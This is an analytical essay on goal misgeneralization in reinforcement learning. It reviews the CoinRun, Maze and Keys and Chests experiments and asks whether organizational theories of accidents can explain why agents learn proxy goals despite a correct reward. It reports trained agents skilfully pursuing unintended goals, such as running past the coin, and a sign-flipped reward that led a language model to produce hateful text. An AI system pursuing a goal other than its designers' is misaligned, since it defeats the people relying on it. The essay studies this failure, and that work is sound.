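# Goal misgeneralization under a correct reward as a test of organizational accounts of misalignment

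## What do organizational accounts of misalignment claim, and what would count against them?

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents became good at getting there. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

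This failure is called goal misgeneralization. A trained system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. Organizational accounts are one family of explanations for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend. They attribute misalignment to who makes decisions at the developer, which checks and incentives exist, and what happens to warnings. The CoinRun agents seem hard for these accounts to explain, because a careless developer's most obvious mistake would be to get the reward wrong, and the reward seems to have been correct.

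### From reward to goal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, and a formula that the designers wrote returns a number, the reward, for what happens. In CoinRun, the reward is 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. The reward is usually written as a function $R(s, a, s')$ of the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that maps an observation (here the pixels on the screen) to an action. The policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts to favour whatever behaviour brought more reward. The designers write the reward and pick the levels, but nobody writes the policy by hand.

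The reward can favour one policy over another only where the two earn different amounts on the training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each. The intended goal, meaning what the designers want the system to pursue, was reaching the coin. Moving right was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, a coin-seeking policy and a right-seeking policy made much the same moves and earned the same reward, so more training on such levels does not favour either one.

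Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state this in general form in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Let $f_\theta$ be the function that a network computes with parameters $\theta$, and let $s(f_\theta, D_{train})$ be its score on the training data. Misgeneralization becomes possible when two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both score well on $D_{train}$ but behave differently on $D_{test}$, the situations the system meets after training. The training data then fit two goals equally well, which is known as underdetermination. Which setting training produces depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training algorithm to settle on one solution among those that fit the data, and partly on luck, such as the random initial values of the parameters.

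Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that transfer, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost every real task needs varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies, so in their view the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect it to favour proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that are denser, meaning they provide more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care much more about food and love.

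A correct reward here means one that scores behaviour as the designers intend in every situation where the agent receives it. This condition distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where, as Shah and colleagues explain, the designers' specification has a flaw they did not foresee. It also excludes simple mistakes, such as when researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of a reward while tidying their code. The language model they were training produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. An organizational account can easily explain that failure, since nobody checked the code change or watched the run, but CoinRun involved no comparable mistake.

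### Four theories of accidents

Organizational accounts of AI failure borrow from older work on reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Until the late 1970s, as Downer recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the causes of technological disasters were almost entirely a matter for engineers. The British sociologist Barry Turner changed that. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, found recurring features in the public inquiries into three major disasters, including rigid institutional beliefs, lesser problems that distracted from larger ones, and complaints from outsiders that the organization disregarded. During what he called an incubation period, events at odds with the organization's beliefs accumulate and people miss or misread them, until some incident sets off the disaster. Turner called this a failure of foresight. If there were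 warnings, somebody could in principle have acted on them and prevented the disaster. He did not promise that organizations would manage this in practice, and the retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes him on the ultimate limits "upon our ability to prevent disaster".

A group around the University of California at Berkeley developed high reliability theory by studying organizations that would be expected to have accidents but rarely do, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the traits these organizations share, drawing on the organizational theorist Karl Weick: safety as a strategic priority, careful design and procedures, redundancy, decisions made at low levels, constant training (often in simulators), a vigilant culture, and limited learning by trial and error. The last trait seems at odds with machine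 learning, which works by trial and error. Presumably the trials to limit are the developer's own, such as releasing a system to see what it does. High reliability theory is the most optimistic of the four theories about what good organization can achieve.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, was much less hopeful. He wrote about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for the President's Commission, then in an article, *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981), and a book, *Normal Accidents*. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory in terms of two properties of a system. A system is complex when its parts can interact in ways that designers did not anticipate and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when it has little slack, so that processes run fast and in a fixed order and a failure spreads before anyone can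 step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argues that small failures there will sooner or later combine into a large one. He calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means inevitable, though such accidents are rare.

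Perrow writes that in the pure case of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, "no one did anything seriously wrong". Four things went wrong there. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could have coped with any of the four alone. According to Downer, moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that fed cold water to the cooling system, the backup valves happened to be shut, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were shut. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted.

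Perrow disagrees with Turner here. Stuck valves and obscured lights are routine in any working plant, so nothing marked the ones at Three Mile Island as warnings before the accident, and some accidents are therefore unavoidable however good the management. But Perrow thinks that system accidents are far less common than component failure accidents, which are preventable, and he counts the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez among the avoidable disasters. He also concedes that the company at Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but claims that one would have happened eventually even if it had. That claim rests on a counterfactual, and the same difficulty arises with AI, because showing that an organization had bad practices does not show that good ones would have helped.

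The last of the four accounts is the engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or a whole management, acts on a process, gets feedback from it, and chooses its next action using a process model, meaning its beliefs about how the process works. Other controllers oversee it, up to executives and regulators. In STAMP, safety means keeping the system within certain constraints, and accidents come from inadequate control rather than broken parts, so a loss can occur even when every component works as designed. Leveson argues that repairs after an accident should address the organization that let control weaken, not only the event that set the accident off. STAMP is the easiest of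 the four accounts to apply to CoinRun, where no component broke.

### The theories applied to AI

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI, mostly to ask how systems that contain AI fail. They seldom address the narrower question of how a network acquires a goal.

Williams and Yampolskiy combine normal accident theory with high reliability theory and expect more normal accidents as AI takes on a larger role, because it makes the surrounding system harder to understand. They aim to study the properties of systems near accidents rather than look for a root cause, which already departs somewhat from the idea that each failure has a culpable step behind it. On alignment, they go further and write that the designer's goal (a useful agent) and the agent's goal (maximum reward) always diverge, which attributes the problem to the method rather than to anyone's mistake. The CoinRun agents complicate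 this claim about the agent's goal, since they left the reward uncollected in the middle of the level.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argue that a normal accident with AI is only a matter of time. They add two factors to Perrow's complexity and coupling. The first is availability, since anyone can download a model, unlike a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that models learn from a subset of the world and generalize poorly beyond it. Incompleteness resembles the CoinRun failure, but they are describing poor performance rather than skillful pursuit of the wrong goal. They call for regulation and looser coupling (for example, a confirmation screen between a language model and a car's brakes), so they believe that organization matters. But if some accidents will happen regardless, it is hard to see how every accident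 could be traced to a step someone left out. They also apply Perrow's theory a little generously, presenting Chernobyl as having unfolded the way it describes, although Perrow counts Chernobyl among the avoidable accidents.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes the strongest case for looking at management. Dobbe's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Faulty sensors and a badly designed automatic system explain the crashes at one level, but the US House of Representatives found other causes, including financial pressure to match a rival aircraft, mistaken assumptions about the technology and the pilots, a culture of concealment, and Boeing's excessive influence over its own oversight. Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. One is that developers should assume their system will fail and show that they know what to do when it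 does. This advice makes little sense if a well-run developer could rule out failure. Dobbe does not claim in his summary of Leveson's work that every misaligned goal is a fault of process.

The same theories inform advice to developers about catastrophic risk, such as appointing a chief risk officer, commissioning outside red teams to look for hazards, and widening access to a new model in stages. People who give this advice usually acknowledge that complex systems will have accidents anyway and that the task is to keep those accidents from becoming catastrophes.

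Barrett and colleagues come closest to the CoinRun problem. They apply STAMP and its hazard analysis to how people could lose control of AI systems. They say that their framework does not try to address alignment and that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard, but one of their scenarios almost describes CoinRun. The controller believes that the model pursues X, but training has produced a model that pursues Y, and the evaluations before deployment do not reveal the difference. They classify this as a flaw in the controller's process model, meaning that the people in charge believed something false about the system. That seems right but incomplete, because a false belief need not be negligent. Downer calls failures caused by a well-founded but false technical belief "epistemic accidents".

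### The strong form, the weak form and the test

An organizational account can take a strong or a weak form, and the form determines what evidence bears on it. The strong form is that every misaligned goal results from a process fault, meaning a step that the developer omitted or did badly, judged by what it could have known at the time. The weak form is only that better processes make misaligned goals rarer.

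None of the writers above asserts the strong form, but a plain reading of accident theory leads to it. Downer observes that disaster theorists, including Perrow, implicitly treat every accident that is not a normal accident as foreseeable in principle, with only social, psychological and organizational barriers in the way. The CoinRun failure does not look like a normal accident, because it involved one network with one wrong goal and no cascade of small faults. If only those two kinds of accident exist, the failure was preventable, and applying the same reasoning to every misaligned goal gives the strong form. Downer thinks this process of elimination is a mistake, which is why he needed a new term. The strong form also matters in practice, because if it were true, a developer that ran its work well enough would have no separate technical problem of wrong goals left to solve.

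A single case cannot refute the weak form. Evidence would count against this form if it showed that misaligned goals turn up just as often whatever developers do, or that no developer can choose the things that make them rarer. People who study disasters seldom get such evidence. Perrow complains that investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant that failed, and that nobody visits the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Machine-learning researchers can get this evidence more easily because they can retrain the agent with one thing changed and count the failures, as Langosco and colleagues did with the position of the coin.

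The strong form is a claim about every case, and so one good counterexample is enough. The argument that CoinRun supplies one goes like this:

1. The reward was correct.
2. The developer omitted no step and did none badly, judged by what it could have known at the time.
3. The agent nevertheless learned a goal other than the intended one.
4. So at least one misaligned goal traces to no process fault, and the strong form is false.

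The argument is valid, and its hardest premise to dispute is that the agent learned a wrong goal, provided "goal" can be defined without finding desires inside a network. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through the test levels. Let $p_{agt}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if it came from an agent optimizing some reward, and $p_{dev}(\tau)$ its probability if it came from a device, a mechanism that runs a policy without optimizing anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward on the test levels is low and, on average, $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$. Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. It requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other goal. Even if someone objects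 to the word "goal", an agent that runs skilfully past the coin is still a problem for its developer.

That leaves two premises that a defender of the strong form could deny. One is that the reward was correct. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which seems correct, but a policy of going right earned just as much on the training levels. A defender may argue that a reward combined with levels on which two goals earn the same specifies neither goal. The mistake would then be in the specification, which is the developer's responsibility.

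The other is that the developer did every step well. Somebody decided where the coin would lie in training, and a defender may call that decision the process fault. Whether it was one depends on what the developer could have known. A standard based on hindsight is too high. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it released toxic gas, and the inspectors came back, found an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Judged that way, every failure has a fault behind it, and no experiment could count against the strong form. Counting only what the developer happened to know sets the standard too low, because ignorance would then excuse any failure. Turner's disasters include many organizations that did not know what outsiders had been telling them for years. "Could have known" therefore has to include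 what a competent search would have found, and the dispute over the CoinRun levels is largely about how much that would have been.

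## What did the CoinRun, Maze and Keys and Chests agents do?

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported four results, including the CoinRun one. The group trained agents on three simple games, then changed the levels and watched where the agents went. People had discussed this kind of failure online since at least 2016, but as far as the group knew, nobody had produced it in a trained agent. They called it an "objective robustness failure". The 2022 conference version, with Langosco as first author, took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, changed the objects in one experiment and added a formal test of whether an agent has a goal.

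### Levels, pixels and training

The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built to test whether agents learn skills or memorize levels. A program generates each level at random within fixed rules, choosing the layout, the graphics and the positions of obstacles and enemies, so the supply is almost unlimited. Agents that train on only a few levels tend to memorize them, and Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent may need as many as 10,000 levels before it plays new ones about as well as familiar ones. Langosco's group used 100,000, so memorized routes are an unlikely explanation for what their agents did.

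The level generator still keeps some things fixed. In CoinRun it varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, but Cobbe and colleagues designed the game with the coin always at the far right. Langosco's group trained on this standard version and changed only the test levels. For the maze with cheese, they changed the training levels instead, fixing the cheese in a corner where the standard game places it at random.

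The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions. The image has no labels for objects such as coins or walls, so the network has to learn from the reward which pixel patterns matter.

The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state. The agent plays many copies of the game for 256 steps each. The algorithm then compares the results with the critic's predictions and makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable and those that turned out worse less probable. It limits how far one update can shift these probabilities so that a lucky streak does not make the policy much worse. This cycle repeats for 200 million steps, which takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Each step of delay multiplies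 a reward's value by 0.999, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 90% of an immediate one.

An ordinary Procgen test uses new levels from the same generator as the training levels. Here the researchers changed the generator's rules for the test. In the basic version of each experiment, the agent never trained on levels made under the changed rules, so rewards from such levels never adjusted its parameters, and its behaviour in the test depended on what it had already learned.

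### CoinRun

On the test levels, the coin lay in a random place that the agent could reach. The researchers distinguished failures in which the agent died or got stuck on the way from failures in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. The agent generally ran past the coin, which is a failure of the second kind. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent still dodged monsters and obstacles, and after it passed the coin the game eventually timed out with a reward of zero. Langosco's group also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published, and it behaved the same way.

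The agents got some of the coins because many lie on or near the path to the right. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a similar agent got the coin on 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could plausibly come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, with no attraction to the coin at all. So the number of coins collected is poor evidence about the agent's goal. The levels on which the agent ran past a coin it could easily have taken are much better evidence.

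Koch and colleagues described the learned goal as reaching the right end of the level. A later test, with an end wall that the agent could pass through, suggests that "move right" is more accurate. The failure became rarer when the coin was elsewhere in some training levels.

### Two mazes

In Maze, the agent is a mouse that earns its reward by finding cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training but could be anywhere during testing. In testing, the agent still went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese. Maze perhaps demonstrates skill better than CoinRun, because the agent has to find a route to the corner through a maze it has never seen.

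At least one agent of this kind partly learned the intended goal as well as a wrong one, so "ignored" is too strong. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that the same researchers had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the dividing square, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, and the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was near. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context.

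In the other maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a random place, so position gave no clue to the goal. Each test maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its training object, but not both. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102). In the 2021 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose between a yellow star and a red gem, and it also favoured colour. Going to the yellow gem in the first test counts as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

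*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports reasons to doubt that these agents care more about colour than about shape. The game draws a picture 512 pixels wide and shrinks it to 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the 89% may therefore come from mazes in which the agent could not see the red line.

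Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a 5 by 5 maze in which both objects stay visible, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial parameters and the training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. They suggest this is because yellow on a screen is red plus green, and the network receives red, green and blue as three separate grids of numbers. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and training favors neither. An agent that relies on green will also find a green line, but may miss a red one. This seems to explain only part of the agents' preferences. Among 100 further agents trained on black backgrounds, the choice between a red and a green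 line explained a little over half of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$).

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. These agents saw larger images (128 by 128 pixels) and different shapes, so this result and the 2022 one can both be right. But a developer who knew only the 2022 result would have predicted the wrong preference for these agents.

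### Keys and Chests

The last experiment, suggested by Matthew Barnett, uses a maze that contains keys and chests. When the agent touches a key, the game adds it to an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears, and the agent earns its reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels reversed that ratio.

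Suppose a training level has four keys and eight chests. The agent can open at most four chests, and each key it picks up will probably open one because chests are plentiful. Going after keys is then nearly the same as going after reward. If a test level instead has eight keys and four chests, the agent can still open only four chests, so four of the keys are useless and a detour to fetch them only delays the reward.

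The Keys and Chests agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys shown in the inventory display, with chests still unopened. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The 2022 version suggests that the agent learned this goal partly because, in training, keys gave more frequent feedback than opened chests and still tracked the reward.

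Moving right in CoinRun earned full reward on the training levels. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy even during training, because a key earns no reward until the agent takes it to a chest, but the agent learned it anyway. The harm was also milder than in CoinRun, since this agent still opened chests and often lost only time. The test levels contained no new kind of object and no object in a position excluded from training. Changing the ratio of keys to chests was enough to separate the proxy from the intended goal, and a developer could easily overlook such a change.

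### A failure of goal or of skill?

Agents often do badly on unfamiliar levels because they can no longer play. For example, Langosco and colleagues corrupted an agent's observations by changing the image contrast. Such an agent and the one that runs past the coin may both score zero, but they pose different risks. An incompetent agent can do damage only by accident, as when a self-driving car fails to brake. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach a bad outcome, so it becomes more dangerous as its skills improve.

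Researchers can check whether an agent has retained its skills by scoring it on the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such a check on distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended one. The check uses a second reward function, absent from training, that rewards pursuing the proxy. Agents that had lost their skills would score badly on both rewards. In these experiments, proxy return was high when true return was low, so the agents that failed at the intended goal could still pursue the proxy.

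Someone could object that the CoinRun agent does lack a skill, the ability to recognize a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found evidence suggesting that the internal state of agents trained with PPO on CoinRun does not represent the coin at all. If an agent cannot tell a coin from the background, it could hardly choose to run past it.

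The objection has some force against definitions like Shah and colleagues', which depend on whether the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. The CoinRun agent could reach most places in a level, but if Trinh and colleagues are right, nothing in its network connected the coin with where to go. It seems more natural to count that missing connection as part of the wrong goal than as a lack of skill, because jumping and dodging helped the agent earn its reward, while recognizing coins was never necessary. The objection fails for the maze agent, which went to the corner in some mazes even though Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in its network that track the cheese's position.

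Brown and Young give a different kind of evidence that agents like these have something worth calling goals. They let 108 agents choose between 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. They modelled each agent's choices by giving every object a score, so that the agent would choose $A$ over $B$ with probability $\sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, and an agent that broke down on new levels would not rank them consistently.

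### Agents and devices

Whoever watches the agent still has to judge whether its behaviour is goal-directed, and the 2022 paper tries to make that judgment precise. It uses a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by its goals. A falling stone is better explained by its mechanism, because Newton's laws predict a curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is better explained by its goal, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal, while a description of the mechanism is a huge list of numbers.

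The method turns this comparison into the probabilities $p_{agt}$ and $p_{dev}$ of an observed path $\tau$. The first is an average over a list of possible goals, each written as a reward function $R$. The second is an average over devices $d$, each a rule that maps what the system observes to an action:

$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta_{agt}(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d \eta_{dev}(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

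The weights $\eta$ state how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the path. If agent and device were equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(agt \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{agt}(\tau)}{p_{agt}(\tau) + p_{dev}(\tau)}$$

Under the 2022 paper's definition, goal misgeneralization requires $p_{agt}$ to be larger than $p_{dev}$ on average. If $p_{dev}$ is larger, the agent failed because it lacked skill.

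Orseau tried this out for Langosco and colleagues on a gridworld, a board of 20 by 20 squares on which the system moves one square at a time. The list of goals contained every accessible square, all equally weighted, plus the position of the intended goal. The calculation allowed an agent to make mistakes, by averaging over every possible error rate. A device could respond only to its last move and to what lay directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. There were four kinds of path:

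| Path | $-\log p_{agt}(\tau)$ | $-\log p_{dev}(\tau)$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps from an unfamiliar start, until the path meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

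The columns show negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation. The path to the old position imitates the maze agent that goes to the corner. The agent explanation fits this path far better than the device explanation (14.1 against 30), because a system with that goal would take a direct route to the distant square, while a rule based only on nearby squares would produce that route only by coincidence. For the random steps, the device explanation is slightly better, and the 0.0674 probability that the system is an agent means odds of about 14 to 1 against it. The method therefore separates the two kinds of failure without looking inside the system.

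It has done this only for paths that the researchers constructed to imitate each kind of behaviour, so the table supports the definition but does not measure the trained agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments. The result also depends on the choice of devices. The devices in the gridworld were very short-sighted, and a richer set of rules would have been a stronger rival. The CoinRun agent might then come out closer to the thermostat, since "keep right and jump when something is in the way" describes much of what it does. The maze agent is harder to describe this way, because no such simple rule leads through an unfamiliar maze to the corner.

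The experiments do not establish exactly which goal an agent had, and Langosco and colleagues caution that goals other than the ones they name could also explain what the agents did. An agent trying to move right and one trying to reach the end of the level would behave the same way in most CoinRun levels, and the maze agent may have been heading for the corner or for the region around it. The argument against the strong form does not depend on settling this, because the designers did not intend any of these goals.

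## Was the reward correct, and what did it leave undecided?

The reward in CoinRun was correct in one sense but not in another. The rule gives the right score in every level, wherever the coin lies. An agent that takes a coin from the middle of a test level earns 10, and an agent that runs past it to the end wall earns 0, which is what the designers wanted. But the rewards the agent received in training did not single out reaching the coin as the goal, because a policy of going right earned just as much reward.

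Langosco and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from goal misgeneralization by how the agent scores. An agent that exploits a flawed reward does something unwanted and scores well, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the same reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case from a three-dimensional game in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, the agent could often follow a second player that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a player that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, repeatedly incurring penalties, and did far worse than a player moving at random. The agent could observe its own past reward, so it had access to the correct score throughout, but it kept following the other player because doing so had always earned reward in training.

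The rewards a rule would give in levels the agent never meets in training have no effect on what the agent learns, even if the rule is correct. Suppose a second CoinRun developer also wants the agent to get the coin but carelessly writes a rule that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the square beside the end wall. If the coin sits on that square in every training level, the two rules return the same number after every move. With the same random seed, training would then produce the same network for both developers, though only one wrote a correct rule.

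### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Shah and colleagues use a model with two parameter settings that score alike in training but behave differently afterwards. The difference is easiest to see in their toy example of an assistant that books flights. The assistant gives each flight the score $\theta_{cost}\cdot\text{cost} + \theta_{stops}\cdot\text{stops} + \theta_{night}\cdot\text{night}$ and books the flight with the highest score. It learns by finding weights that reproduce the past choices of a user, Alice. Her true weights are $(-1, -5, -3)$, meaning that she dislikes cost and night flights, and strongly dislikes stops.

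The training data are two of her bookings. Each time she took a non-stop night flight over two flights with one stop. Written out with the prices, her choices require only that

$$\theta_{stops} \le 3\theta_{cost}, \qquad \theta_{stops} \le \theta_{night} - \theta_{cost}, \qquad \theta_{stops} \le \theta_{night} + \theta_{cost}.$$

Alice's weights satisfy all three conditions, but so do the weights $(1, -5, 2)$, which favour expensive flights at night. An assistant with those weights reproduces both bookings, but it can pick the flight Alice would like least from a new list. Both training examples are correct, but they do not even determine whether Alice minds paying more.

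Shah and colleagues base their definition of goal misgeneralization on this picture. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. A system can therefore have several training goals at once, as the flight assistant does. Misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with a different goal.

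They also distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the formula they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. In CoinRun these were getting the coin, a rule that rewards getting the coin, and moving right. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization from a gap between the design and revealed ones. Under this scheme, the CoinRun feedback was correct but underspecified. The scheme is less clear about where the training levels belong, and a defender of the strong form can use that ambiguity.

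### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Some ambiguity about a goal is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort ambiguity into two kinds. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent and tries to infer which reward function it is maximizing. Many reward functions fit any behaviour, much as many goals fit the CoinRun rewards, and Langosco and colleagues treat the two problems as analogous.

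Representational unidentifiability concerns only how someone writes a reward down. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether a person counts money in dollars or cents. In general, $R$ and $\alpha R + c$ lead to the same best behaviour in every environment for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. No observation can separate them, and nobody needs to. (The constant is harmless because the agents in this theory never stop acting. CoinRun ends when the agent touches the coin, so a bonus for every step would pay the agent to stay away from it.)

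Experimental unidentifiability is the dangerous kind because reward functions that fit everything the observer has seen can predict different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest route to square $x$. The observer can't tell whether only $x$ is rewarding or whether square $y$ is too, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest route to $x$. If the observer moves the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$, then $y$ must be rewarding. The coin and the right-hand end of a CoinRun level are confounded in the same way.

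Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments freely can quickly remove all of the experimental ambiguity about the reward. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, discarding the rejected states until only the best remains, and then finds the worst state in the same way. The observer then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and repeatedly halves the range of possible odds to estimate the state's reward. Because one environment can test all the states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of one per cent, about 20 environments are enough. A single environment gives much worse estimates. In mazes of 100 squares with a top reward of 10, the best single-maze estimate they found was still wrong by more than 5 on some square.

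This result favours the defender of the strong form, because a developer who picks training levels resembles the observer and could in principle pick levels that separate the goals. However, Amin and Singh's observer can connect states in any way and starts with a complete list of those that could matter, which a developer training a network on screen images does not have.

### What picks one solution out of many?

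The same ambiguity occurs outside games. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on fresh data of the kind used in training. Its simplest example is a standard epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of roughly $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference.

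For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early counts equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of $D$. More early case counts would not help, so epidemiologists use other data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

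They contrast such failures with what they call structural ones, where the desired model scores worse in training. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate model on those photographs had to use the ink. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that went for the coin would have scored as well in training as one that went right, so the developer could have had the intended agent without giving up any training performance.

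D'Amour and colleagues look for underspecification by retraining a model with small changes, usually only a new random seed, and checking whether the copies behave differently in stress tests. In one test, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several near-interchangeable genetic variants they used. The predictors were about equally accurate on British patients, but their accuracy varied far more on a "non-British" group. A predictor's accuracy on the first group was barely correlated with its accuracy on the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

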